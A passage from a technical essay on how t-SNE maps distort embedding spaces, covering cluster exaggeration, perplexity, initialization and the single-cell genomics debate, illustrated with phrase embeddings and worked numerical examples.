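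The volume of a ball grows as its radius raised to the power of the number of dimensions. Suppose phrases are spread evenly through a ten-dimensional region, and 10 of them lie within distance 1 of phrase A. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so about 10,240 phrases lie within distance 2. On a page, doubling the radius multiplies the area by only 4. If the 10 nearest phrases fill a disc of radius 1 and the others are packed equally tightly, a disc holding all 10,240 needs a radius of 32.

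Phrases moderately far from A therefore end up much too far from it on the map. Under SNE, each of them pulls on A's dot very weakly, because the bell curve is almost zero at that distance. But there are thousands of them, and together they pull all the dots towards the centre.

t-SNE replaces the bell curve on the map with a curve that falls more slowly, the Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom. This is the "t" in its name. If r(i, j) is the distance between two dots, then

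w(i, j) = 1 / (1 + r(i, j)²) and q(i, j) = w(i, j) / Σ w(k, l), summed over all pairs of different dots, in both orders.

A curve like this has heavy tails. Between distances of 1 and 3, a bell curve with bandwidth 1 falls from 0.607 to 0.011, while w falls only from 0.5 to 0.1. At a distance of 32, w is still about 0.001, but the bell curve is effectively zero.

Because the Student-t curve has a heavy tail, a large distance on the map can represent a moderate distance in the embedding space. In the example, the affinity across pairs is 0.223 times the affinity within a pair. If dots within a pair are 1 apart, a bell curve with bandwidth 1 gives this ratio when dots in different pairs are 2 apart, as in the data. The Student-t curve gives it when they are 2.82 apart. Moderately distant phrases can therefore spread out without pulling everything towards the centre. This lets gaps open between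 groups, but it also makes the gaps wider on the page than in the data.

### Measuring the mismatch

t-SNE scores a map by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

KL = Σ p(i, j) ln(p(i, j) / q(i, j)), summed over all pairs in both orders.

The divergence is 0 if every affinity on the map equals the corresponding affinity in the embedding space, and positive otherwise.

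A natural way to draw the four phrases is as a rectangle with short sides of length 1, for A–B and C–D, and long sides of length 2. This gets every distance right except the diagonals, which are 2.24 instead of 2. w is 0.5 along a short side, 0.2 along a long side and 0.167 along a diagonal. The sum of w over all pairs, counted in both orders, is 3.467, and dividing by it gives map affinities of 0.144, 0.058 and 0.048. The short sides contribute 0.125 to the divergence, the long sides −0.062 and the diagonals −0.034, for a total of 0.029.

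Other arrangements score better:

| Distance within a pair | Distance between pairs | Affinity within a pair | Affinity along a long side | Affinity along a diagonal | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.144 | 0.058 | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 2.74 | 0.173 | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.181 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 1.87 | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0 |

The target similarities, computed from the embedding space, are 0.173 for two phrases in the same pair and 0.039 for two phrases in different pairs. The pairs are 2 apart in that space, but placing them 3 apart on the page instead of 2 cuts the divergence by about nine-tenths, even though the gap is then 50% too wide. If the phrases within each pair stay 1 apart on the page, the divergence is lowest with a gap of about 2.74, which is 37% too wide.

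If the short sides can change too, the best map collapses each pair to a single point, with the two points 1.87 apart, and the divergence is exactly 0. A reader would see two dots and might conclude that the model represents the two durations identically, when in the data they are half as far apart as a duration and a country.

The total collapse depends on how regular the example is. In a real group of phrases, some are closer together than others, and the dots spread out to show this. The wider gap comes from using a bell curve for the data and a heavier-tailed curve for the map, so it doesn't depend on having only four phrases.

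A result from van der Maaten and Hinton suggests that something similar can happen with real data. They mapped 6,000 images of handwritten digits, then tried to identify each digit from its nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.75% using the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% using only the two map coordinates. However, this version of t-SNE also used 54,000 other images to calculate the affinities, which could account for some of the lower error rate.

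### Which mistakes cost more

The divergence weights each pair by its affinity in the embedding space, so misplacing close neighbours increases it most. Two bad maps of the four phrases illustrate this.

In one map, all four dots are at the same point. This wrongly joins the durations to the countries, and the divergence is 0.27. In the other map, A is on top of C and B is on top of D, with the two points 1.87 apart. This separates both pairs of true neighbours, and the divergence is 0.81. It rises to 3.09 if the points are 10 apart, and keeps rising without limit as they move further apart. The second map also puts unrelated phrases together, but that slightly lowers its divergence, so the whole penalty comes from separating the neighbours.

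van der Maaten and Hinton intended this imbalance, since they wanted the method to preserve local structure. It is helpful to someone asking whether a phrase's close neighbours have ended up somewhere else on the map. It is less helpful for the argument from a cluster on the map to a cluster in the embedding space, because that argument fails when strangers end up together, and this is the cheaper mistake. The cost is still above zero, though, and the method does push strangers apart when they are close on the page.

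### Attraction and repulsion

To reduce the divergence, t-SNE calculates its gradient, which gives the direction in which each dot should move. If yᵢ is the position of dot i, the push on it is

4 Σⱼ (p(i, j) − q(i, j)) w(i, j) (yⱼ − yᵢ).

The last factor points from dot i to dot j. When p is larger than q, the dots are too far apart for their affinity in the embedding space, and i moves towards j. When q is larger, i moves away. Van der Maaten and Hinton compare this to springs between every pair of dots.

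In the rectangle with pairs 2 apart, p − q is 0.029 for A and B, −0.019 for A and C, and −0.010 for A and D, so A moves towards B and away from both countries, C and D. When the pairs are 3 apart, p − q becomes slightly positive for A and C and for A and D, so the pairs start to move back together.

The formula also separates into two forces. The part with p always pulls dots together, but it is strong only between dots whose phrases are neighbours in the embedding space. The part with q always pushes dots apart, and it acts between all dots, whatever their phrases mean. The empty space between two clusters on a finished map results from the balance between these forces.

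In the 2008 version, the dots start in a tiny random cloud at the centre of the page and move 1,000 times. Each move also carries over part of the previous one, which speeds up progress and helps the dots avoid getting stuck in an arrangement that small moves cannot improve, even though a better one exists. They can still get stuck, because there are many such arrangements.

van der Maaten and Hinton reduce this problem with a trick they call early exaggeration. For the first 50 steps, they multiply every p by 4. The map affinities q must still sum to 1, so nearly all of them are now too small, and neighbours pull together harder than the final map requires. True neighbours form tight clumps with empty space between them, and whole clumps can then move past one another to find a better overall layout. Afterwards, p returns to its normal value and the clumps loosen.

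van der Maaten (2013), in *Barnes-Hut-SNE*, multiplied the affinities by 12 and did so for 250 steps. He found that exaggeration becomes more important as datasets grow, because clusters have less room to move around.

### Handling thousands of phrases

Cho and colleagues mapped 5,000 phrases, which make about 12.5 million pairs. Ordinary t-SNE calculates a force for each pair at each of its 1,000 steps. The time and memory it needs grow with the square of the number of phrases, and van der Maaten says this limits the method to a few thousand points. Barnes-Hut-SNE, the version that Cho and colleagues used, avoids most of this computation with two approximations.

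The first approximation concerns attraction. Phrases that are far apart in the embedding space have affinities of almost zero, so the program keeps only the affinities between each phrase and its nearest neighbours and sets the rest to exactly zero. The number of neighbours is three times the perplexity, so at a perplexity of 30 each phrase keeps 90. To find them quickly, the program sorts the embeddings into a tree of nested balls, which lets it skip regions too far away to contain a neighbour.

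The second approximation concerns repulsion, which acts between all dots and so can't be cut off in the same way. van der Maaten (2014), in *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms*, a longer version of the earlier paper, borrows a method that astronomers use to simulate the gravity of large numbers of stars:

1. Divide the page into four rectangles, then divide each of those into four, and continue until no rectangle contains more than one dot.
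2. For each rectangle, record the number of dots and their average position.
3. To calculate the repulsion on a dot, start with the largest rectangle. If it is small compared with its distance from the dot, treat everything inside it as one heavy dot at the average position. Otherwise, look at the four rectangles inside it.

If 200 country names are in a small, distant rectangle of the map, the program can calculate one force for the whole group instead of 200. A setting called θ controls how large a rectangle can be, relative to its distance, before the program has to divide it into smaller ones. At θ = 0, the program calculates every force individually.

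With θ at 0.5, van der Maaten mapped 70,000 images of handwritten digits in 645 seconds. He estimated that the ordinary method would take days. On smaller samples, where he could run both methods, they placed almost the same share of images closest to an image of a different digit. Approximating the repulsion is therefore unlikely to be a major weakness of the map in Cho and colleagues' paper.

If no country phrase is among the 90 nearest neighbours of any duration phrase, and vice versa, cutting off the affinities leaves no direct attraction between the two groups. The distance between them on the map then depends on repulsion, any links through other groups and where the dots started.

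### What directions and sizes on the map mean

The map affinities depend only on the distances between dots. Rotating, reflecting or sliding the whole map leaves these distances unchanged, and therefore the divergence too. A map with the countries on the left is exactly as good as its mirror image, so the axes have no meaning of their own. De Bodt and colleagues recommend removing tick marks and axis labels from such maps, because the marks and labels make it look as if readers can measure something along the axes.

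The size of a cluster on the map is also a poor guide to its size in the embedding space, because each phrase has its own bandwidth. Suppose that the two countries are less alike than the two durations, with a squared distance of 2 between C and D instead of 1, while the other distances and the perplexity of 2.3 stay the same. C still has one nearer phrase and two equally distant ones, and only one division of its affinity among them has a perplexity of 2.3. The search for a bandwidth therefore gives D 0.691 and A and B 0.154 each, as before. Every joint affinity is the same as in the original example, so the best map is also the same and shows the two pairs as equally tight.

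t-SNE expands dense clusters and shrinks sparse ones because it measures distance relative to how crowded each region is. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) demonstrates this with two artificial clusters, one 10 times as spread out as the other, which appear about the same size on the t-SNE maps. The original data had only two dimensions, so a lack of room on the page could not have caused the change in size.

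For the same reason, t-SNE can magnify very small differences. If all the embeddings of one topic were almost identical, t-SNE could still spread them across a large area of the page.

Adding the same amount to every squared distance also leaves the affinities unchanged, because the top and bottom of the formula for p(j|i) shrink by the same factor, which cancels. Squared distances of 97 within a pair and 100 across pairs would give the same affinities as squared distances of 1 and 4, although the distances would be 9.85 and 10 rather than 1 and 2. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property in its proofs about false clusters.

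### How PCA and UMAP differ

Large distances on a PCA plot, such as the one Sutskever and colleagues made of example phrases, reflect large distances in the data, and PCA doesn't adjust to local crowding. With the four phrases, one of its two directions would separate the durations from the countries, leaving only one for the differences within both pairs. UMAP is much more like t-SNE. It also balances attraction between neighbours against repulsion between all dots, but its attraction is stronger, which makes clusters more compact. De Bodt and colleagues applied all three methods to 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a language model as a vector of 768 numbers. UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE emphasised smaller groups, such as individual countries within the topic of countries. PCA's plot was a blur because its two directions captured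 less than 7% of the variation. Across this and three biological datasets, t-SNE was best at keeping each point's 10 nearest neighbours, but PCA was better at preserving distances across the whole dataset.

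## Whether clusters on the map exist in the embedding space

Anyone who uses a t-SNE map to judge whether a model has learned meaning first has to assume that phrases that cluster on the map also cluster in the embedding space. Mathematicians have proved the converse, that t-SNE will show the clusters in the data if they are clear enough. But a person looking at a map has to infer what the data contain from the picture, which is fairly safe for judging which phrases are near one another but unsafe for judging how far apart the groups are.

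### Clusters that t-SNE is sure to show

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, studied early exaggeration, the opening stage in which t-SNE multiplies the affinities to pull neighbours together more strongly. They proved that a cluster of dots shrinks at an exponential rate during this stage until it reaches a size that depends on its affinity to points outside it. If that affinity is almost zero, the dots end up in a tiny ball.

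The proof needs three conditions. First, any two phrases in the same cluster must have at least about a tenth of the affinity they would have if every phrase split its affinity equally among the phrases in its cluster. Second, the exaggeration factor and step size must suit the number of phrases; the usual settings work for up to roughly 20,000 phrases. Third, all the dots must start very close together.

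Large clusters can fail to meet the theorem's condition on affinities. Barnes-Hut-SNE at a perplexity of 30 keeps only 90 neighbours per phrase, so in a cluster of 200 country names, some pairs have an affinity of exactly zero. The cluster may still appear on the map, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem also leaves open the possibility that two clusters shrink onto the same spot, although Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, dealt with it by following the centre of each cluster and proving that the centres stay apart. They count a cluster as fully visible if any two of its dots are at most half as far from each other as they are from any dot outside it. With a probability of at least 99%, every cluster is visible in this sense if the data meet two conditions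 on distance:

- Distances within a cluster are nearly equal. For some value b, every squared distance in the cluster is at least b/(1 + γ), and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b.
- Distances between clusters are larger. Every squared distance between two clusters is at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of their two values of b.

The number γ measures how uneven the distances within clusters are. For 5,000 phrases and γ = 0.1, squared distances must be at least 0.91b within a cluster and at least 1.85b between clusters. Phrases in different clusters must therefore be at least about 1.36√b apart, which seems achievable.

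Real phrases would often break the first condition, because "law school" and "the law school" probably have almost the same embedding. If one pair in a cluster has a squared distance of only b/10, γ must be at least 9, and the clusters must be nearly nine times √b apart.

The theorem also requires the number of clusters, k, to be far below the fifth root of n, which is about 5.5 for 5,000 phrases. The exaggeration factor must be far above k²√n log n, which is about 2,400 for two clusters, while the usual factor is 12. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a typical phrase map, although t-SNE often shows real clusters under much looser conditions. It can also miss real clusters, as Yang, Chen and Corander (2021, cited by Bergam and colleagues) found in real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE did not show even after reasonable tuning.

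For round clouds of points in d dimensions, each with a radius of about √d, Arora and colleagues' theorem requires the centres to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithms. In 1,000 dimensions, the radius is 31.6 and d^(1/4) is 5.6. If the ignored factors bring the required gap to 10, two points from the same cloud are typically 44.7 apart, and two from different clouds are 45.8 apart.

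t-SNE may separate groups that differ in distance by only 2.5%. This helps someone looking for faint groups, but it also means a clear gap on the map can come from a very small difference in the data.

### Clusters that the data lack

Linderman and Steinerberger argue that, with suitable settings, the number of separate clusters on a t-SNE map is at most the number in the data. But they assume that the data are clustered, and someone looking at a phrase map wants to find out whether they are.

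*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* tests t-SNE on 500 points drawn at random from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions, so the data has no clusters. At a perplexity of 2, the map seems to show dramatic clusters. At 30, the same points form a nearly even cloud, which is a fair picture of the data.

The clumps form because, at a perplexity of 2, each point is strongly attracted to only about two others, while all the points repel one another. In any random sample, some points lie slightly closer together than the rest by chance, and these form the clumps. Two points in a clump may well be true nearest neighbours, even though the clump is not separate from the other points in the original data.

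Labels help distinguish these clumps from meaningful ones. If the embeddings were random, a clump would contain a random mixture of phrases. Suppose that 4% of the phrases on a map name countries. The chance that all the phrases in a clump of ten name countries would then be about 1 in 100 trillion, so even a researcher who searched thousands of clumps would almost never find one like this. A clump of mostly country names is therefore good evidence that neighbours in the embedding space tend to be alike, even if the researchers don't report the perplexity.

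A map can also break up a single continuous group. Wattenberg and his co-authors ran t-SNE five times at a perplexity of 2 on points along a knotted loop. Two maps showed an unbroken circle, while the other three had breaks that the loop doesn't have. At a perplexity of 50, all five maps were the same apart from rotation or reflection. Linderman and Steinerberger found that even a straight line came out tangled at the default settings. Phrases about lengths of time might form a similar continuum, from seconds to centuries, and t-SNE could have created a gap on the map between "a few days" and "several weeks".

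The spacing between clusters is even less reliable. In another test, *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* mapped three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. Low perplexities made all three look equally spaced, while a perplexity of 50 gave a good picture of the arrangement. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities tried, including 50, gave a good result. Readers therefore can't rely on any standard perplexity to show the spacing correctly.

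A cluster's size on the map is no better a guide to its spread in the embedding space, as the earlier example of two clusters with a tenfold difference in spread showed. Another test used two groups centred on the same point in 50 dimensions, one 50 times as spread out as the other. At a perplexity of 30, the map showed the wider group surrounding the tighter one, but made the tighter one much too large. At a perplexity of 50, the wider group became a thin ring, which a reader could easily mistake for a one-dimensional structure.

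### The same map from strong and weak clusters

To compare clusters in the data with clusters on the map, researchers need a measure of separation. Bergam and colleagues mainly use the silhouette score. For a single phrase, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is now the phrase's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the phrases in the nearest other cluster. The score for a whole set of clusters is the average over all the phrases. It is close to 1 if the clusters are tiny compared with the gaps between them, and close to 0 if there is hardly any separation. A phrase has a negative score if it is closer on average to another cluster than to its own.

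In the example of two durations and two countries, each phrase is at distance 1 from its partner and distance 2 from the other pair. The silhouette score is therefore (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

Adding 100 to every squared distance turns 1 and 4 into 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20. The silhouette score falls to (10.20 − 10.05)/10.20, or about 0.015. But t-SNE's affinities don't change, as explained earlier, so the map is the same. The best map puts each pair on a single point, which gives the dots a silhouette score of 1 both before and after the addition.

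One way to make this change is to give each phrase its own new dimension, in which it has the value 7.07 and every other phrase has 0. Any two phrases then differ by 7.07 in two of the new dimensions, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. Each new dimension could represent whatever is unique to its phrase.

Bergam and colleagues prove that this works for any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points each. For any fraction between 0 and 1, another dataset has that fraction of the original's silhouette score but exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. They also describe a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 that is the best map for a series of datasets whose own scores range from almost 0 to almost 1, so a reader cannot tell from the map alone which dataset it came from.

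They built such an "impostor" from measurements of gene activity in 2,638 single cells. They shrank all the squared distances between cells, added the same constant to each, and found a set of points with the resulting distances. The impostor's t-SNE map was almost indistinguishable from the original map, but the clusters were much less separated in the impostor data than in the original data.

The impostor keeps the order of the distances. If cell A is closer to B than to C in the original, the same is true in the impostor, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours in both. The two maps are therefore equally good for finding a cell's neighbours, but a reader who uses the gaps to judge how distinct the cell types are will be badly wrong about the impostor.

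It is debatable whether the impostor's clusters are "false". On a plain definition, the two durations still form a cluster after the change, because 10.05 is less than 10.20. If the private dimensions contain only noise, t-SNE has filtered it out, which Bergam and colleagues acknowledge can be useful. But a weak cluster may be real and still easy to disturb. Retraining the model or changing a few words might alter the distances by 1%, which could be enough to rearrange groups that differ by only 1.5%.

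Bergam and colleagues show this fragility with 200 points, all the same distance apart. They changed the distances by at most about 1% and got very different maps. They also prove that near-equal distances can produce every map t-SNE can make. This matters because distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal.

Adding the same amount to every squared distance between n points requires n − 1 dimensions. Cho and colleagues mapped 5,000 phrases from 1,000-dimensional embeddings, so these embeddings cannot be an exact impostor of this kind, but they could be close to one. Bergam and colleagues sampled points from pairs of clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances became more nearly equal as the number of dimensions rose, but the maps looked much the same.

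The exact result also does not hold if PCA is used to reduce the number of dimensions before running t-SNE, because PCA can discard much of what was added. In a test with 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still produced similar maps from data with very different silhouette scores.

### Hidden clusters and hidden outliers

t-SNE can also hide clusters that are easy to see by other methods. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear groups. They then added one point at the average position of all the others. The two groups disappeared from the t-SNE map, while a PCA plot continued to show them.

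A single point can do this because the middle of a high-dimensional cloud is closer to most points than they are to one another. If each cloud has a spread of 1 in every dimension, two points in the same cloud are typically about 63 apart, but each is about 45 from the centre. So the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others and takes up much of their affinity, leaving less to hold each group together.

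Bergam and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to embed 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. They then added 220 artificial points, each an average of a cluster centre and ten random articles. This halved the silhouette score of the five topics on the t-SNE map, even though the articles' own embeddings had not changed.

If a phrase's embedding is the average of its word vectors, long phrases tend to lie nearer the middle of the space than short ones, because averaging cancels out some of what is particular to each word. Mixing long and short phrases on one map might then blur groups that would be clear among the short phrases alone. Someone who sees "law school" and "legal education" far apart on a map can't conclude that the model fails to connect them.

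t-SNE treats outliers very differently. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the greatest distance among those other points. They prove that this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3 on a finished t-SNE map with many points, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In practice, it was seldom above 0.2. Even an isolated phrase has a minimum total affinity to the others, and this pulls its dot towards them.

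In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. These results suggest that t-SNE can hide the most extreme outliers, although Jeon and colleagues consider it suitable for finding outliers. An isolated dot may be worth investigating, but a map without one doesn't show that the data have no outliers.

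### A dispute over maps of cells

Biologists have argued about these questions more than language researchers have, because t-SNE and UMAP maps are standard in single-cell studies. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared such maps with the original measurements and concluded that the distortions make them "counter-productive" for exploring data.

The first test compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on the map. The average mismatch was consistently above 0.7, on a scale where 0 means identical lists and 1 means no overlap. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 of their 30 neighbours. Reducing the number of dimensions with PCA beforehand caused some of the mismatch, but the final step to two dimensions also caused a large mismatch.

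Relations between cell types were also poorly preserved. For each type, Chari and Pachter ranked the other types by distance, and these rankings had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the rankings on the map. They also found groups of three to eight cells that were all about equally far from one another. The distances were large in some groups and small in others, but both kinds of group looked equally scattered on a UMAP map.

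In another test, they merged two sets of pancreatic cells with each of two methods. Both methods mixed the cells to a similar extent, but the UMAP map of one result showed them well mixed and the map of the other showed them apart. Similarly, a researcher comparing phrase maps from two models could wrongly conclude that one model separates countries from durations better when both embedding spaces separate them equally well.

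The most widely repeated argument in "The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" involves a program called Picasso, which forces data into any chosen shape, such as an elephant. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better, on two measures of how well a map preserves the distances between cell types and the spread within each type.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They instead tested how well the maps preserve neighbours and cell types. Across three datasets, a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map identified its type correctly more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time for PCA and the elephant.

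They also measured what share of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the data remained among its ten nearest on the map. The share was more than 15% for t-SNE and UMAP and less than 5% for PCA and the elephant, but no method reached 40%.

These two results are compatible. Suppose that the ten dots nearest to "the Czech Republic" on a map are all country names, but only two of those countries are among its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space. The map is then right about the category but mostly wrong about the individual neighbours. It would support the claim that the model groups countries together, but not that it places a particular country, such as Slovakia, especially close to the Czech Republic.

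Lause and colleagues noticed that their test might be circular. Earlier researchers had assigned the cell types partly by running clustering programs on the same data, which could favour maps that show clusters. They therefore simulated a dataset with known types. Again, t-SNE and UMAP separated the types, while PCA and the elephant did not.

The two sides also appear to disagree about whether the maps lose information about cell types. Chari and Pachter predicted a cell's label less accurately from its neighbours on the map than from its neighbours in more dimensions. Lause and colleagues found that t-SNE and UMAP maps predicted labels at least as well as the original data. But the groups tested different datasets, and Chari and Pachter used 50 neighbours while Lause and colleagues used 10, so neither result refutes the other.

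The silhouette scores matter more for the argument about phrases. Lause and colleagues found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores on t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original data. They suggest that distances in so many dimensions are a poor guide, and that preserving them may be undesirable. Bergam and colleagues would call this increase exaggeration.

Which description is better depends on what the map is for. A biologist looking for cell types benefits from clearer groups and can check them with other measurements. A researcher who says that a language model separates countries from durations is making a claim about the embedding space, so any separation that appears only on the map is not evidence for it.

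The remaining disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Lause and colleagues accept that the maps distort distances, advise against using them for quantitative analysis, and say that anything found on a map needs checking in the original data. They still recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, but Chari and Pachter reject that use.

De Bodt, Kobak and colleagues add in their review that clustering programs attract less criticism, although they arguably distort data more because they force every point into a category. But a list of categories doesn't give the same immediate impression of distance as a picture. The argument has continued in biology, where *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) again lists exaggerated differences between clusters among the methods' shortcomings.

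### Limits on any flat map

Even a perfect method would lose some neighbours. Suppose a model gives "the pitch" one embedding, close to those of phrases for a sports field, a sales talk, a musical note, a sloping roof, tar and a baseball throw. These six phrases are unrelated, so none of their embeddings is close to another. A flat map can show this arrangement for at most five phrases. If six dots all lie within 1 centimetre of "the pitch", at least two of them must be within 1 centimetre of each other.

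Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) study this problem in general in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*. Given a list of which points are neighbours, they ask how many dimensions a map needs to put every pair of neighbours closer together than every pair of non-neighbours. For almost all possible lists, the number of dimensions needed in ordinary space grows in proportion to the number of points. With 5,000 points, it would be more than 100.

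A typical list of this kind is a poor description of phrases, however, because each point in it is a neighbour of about half the others. A phrase might have 10 or 30 close neighbours among thousands. Snoeck and colleagues also consider lists in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. For nearly all of these lists, the required number of dimensions still grows, though slightly more slowly than the logarithm of the number of points.

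This result is weak for a phrase map of normal size. For 5,000 points with 10 neighbours each, the formula gives a minimum of about 1.4 dimensions, which doesn't rule out a two-dimensional map. The true minimum could be much higher. For maps of a few thousand phrases, the measured loss of neighbours in the cell data is more informative than the theorem.

Their result for clustered data is more useful here. Clear clusters generally don't remove the problem, because the map still has to show which points are neighbours within each cluster. The problem becomes much easier if all the members of a cluster are neighbours of one another, since a map that allows some overlap between neighbours and non-neighbours can then put the whole cluster on one point. The theorem doesn't conflict with the guarantee of Arora and colleagues, because a map can show all the clusters correctly and still get many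 neighbours within them wrong, as the maps of cells did.

### What a reader can infer

The features of a map differ greatly in how much they reveal about the embedding space:

| On the map | Reasonable conclusion | Unsafe conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Two phrases are side by side | They probably come from the same part of the embedding space | Each is the other's nearest neighbour |
| A patch contains mostly one kind of phrase | Phrases of that kind tend to be neighbours | They form a strongly separated cluster |
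| Dots form a clump with no common label | It may be worth checking at a higher perplexity | The data contain a cluster |
| There is a wide gap between two groups | Few phrases on one side are likely to have close neighbours on the other | The groups are far apart |
| One cluster is larger than another | None | Its phrases are more varied |
| Two clusters are next to each other | They may be worth comparing in the embedding space | They are more alike than clusters further apart |
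| One dot stands alone | The phrase may be unusual | Phrases without isolated dots are ordinary |
| No clusters are visible | None | The model doesn't group the phrases |

By these standards, the country names on the map in Cho and colleagues' paper are reasonable evidence for the first premise in its weak form. t-SNE is unlikely to have gathered so many of them in one patch unless the 1,000-number embeddings of country names tended to be near one another. The patch doesn't show how much closer they were to one another than to other phrases. The difference could have been large, as in the original four-phrase example, or only 1 or 2%.

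## How to test a particular map

General results about t-SNE can't settle whether country names that appear close together on a particular map are also neighbours in the embedding space. Anyone with the embeddings can check by redrawing the map under different conditions or by comparing each phrase's neighbours on the map with its neighbours in the embedding space. A reader with only the printed figure has to rely on the information in the paper.

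### Perplexity and step size

Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, tested the effect of perplexity, the setting that controls roughly how many neighbours t-SNE uses for each point. Their artificial data had 15,500 points in 50 dimensions, divided into 15 groups that belonged to three larger classes. At a perplexity of 30, the map showed all 15 groups but put the isolated ones in arbitrary places. At 155, which is 1% of the number of points, five small groups from the same class moved together, but fewer points kept their nearest neighbours.

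Perplexities of 20, 50 and 80 gave similar maps of 23,822 cells from mouse brains. A perplexity of 238 pulled related cell types together and lost some fine detail. For large datasets, Kobak and Berens recommend combining a perplexity of 30 with one equal to 1% of the number of points. For 5,000 phrases, 1% is only 50, so combining the two would probably change the map little.

A grouping that appears at one perplexity but not at another may still be real. De Bodt and colleagues compare changing such a setting to adjusting the focus of a microscope, and a map might show individual countries at a low perplexity and continents at a high one. But a patch of country names that appeared at 30 and broke up at 50 would be suspect, because perplexities in the usual range tend to give similar maps.

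The learning rate, which controls how far the points move at each step, matters mainly for large datasets. Kobak and Berens found that the usual default of 200 was too low for their brain-cell dataset, and that the map preserved more neighbours as they raised the rate to about a tenth of the number of points. They recommend a twelfth of the number of points whenever that exceeds 200, which gives about 417 for 5,000 phrases. De Bodt and colleagues advise most users to leave settings like this at their defaults, but that is safe only if the software's defaults suit the size of the dataset.

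### Starting positions and random seeds

t-SNE can start with the dots in random positions or in the positions that PCA gives them, shrunk to a tiny cloud. A random start depends on the seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. Using the same seed again with the same software normally reproduces the map, but this makes the map repeatable, not more accurate.

*Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (Kobak and Linderman, 2021) shows how much the starting positions matter. Becht and colleagues had concluded that UMAP preserves the large-scale arrangement of data better than t-SNE, but they had started t-SNE from random positions and UMAP from an arrangement that already reflected the data. Kobak and Linderman repeated the comparison using both kinds of start for each method.

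The table gives their results for t-SNE on three collections of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. Each collection is named after the researchers who published it. "Distances" is the correlation between distances in the data and distances on the map. "Repeatability" is the correlation between the dots' coordinates on a map of all the cells and their coordinates on maps of random samples of 200,000 cells.

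| Cells | Distances, random start | Distances, PCA start | Repeatability, random start | Repeatability, PCA start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samusik | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Wong | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Han | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

UMAP did about as badly as t-SNE when both started from random positions, so its apparent advantage came from how it was initialized. Starting from PCA improved the maps' repeatability much more than it improved how well they preserved distances. On the Han cells, the maps agreed closely with one another but still preserved distances poorly.

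In Kobak and Berens's artificial data, the starting positions mainly changed where the groups went. They made no difference to how many nearest neighbours the map preserved, which matters more for the argument about phrases. If Cho and colleagues used random starting positions, that would be a good reason not to read anything into which patches are next to the countries, but only a weak reason to doubt the patch of countries itself.

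A random start can also split groups that belong together. Kobak and Linderman ran t-SNE on 7,000 points sampled from a slightly noisy circle and got a knot from a random start but a circle from a PCA start. On the map of brain cells, a random start broke each of three major classes into several islands and mixed up the islands of different classes. Two separate patches of country names on a map made from a random start would therefore be weak evidence that the model distinguishes two kinds of country.

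Kobak and Linderman argue that software should use an informative start by default. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2024) reports that most t-SNE programs now use PCA for this. In an example from *Preserving global structure*, a guide to the t-SNE program openTSNE, a PCA start brought points of the same colour closer together, and adding cosine distance helped further. Cosine distance with the standard start had left some colours on opposite sides of the map. However, Kobak and Berens found that with a PCA start, small, very distinct clusters in one collection of retina cells ended up in the middle of the map instead of at its edge.

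### Why a stable map can still be wrong

An obvious test is to draw the map several times. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) examined how much this can reveal. They made large sets of maps, or ensembles, from 31 datasets and published the collection of more than a million maps. They used only UMAP, at its default settings, so their results don't show how often t-SNE has the same problems.

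To measure stability, they drew 1,000 maps of each dataset with fewer than 100,000 points, 100 of each larger dataset with up to 2 million, and 10 of each dataset bigger than that. They then calculated the Procrustes distance between each dataset's first map and each of its other maps. This is the difference that remains after moving, rotating, resizing and, if necessary, flipping one map to match the other as closely as possible.

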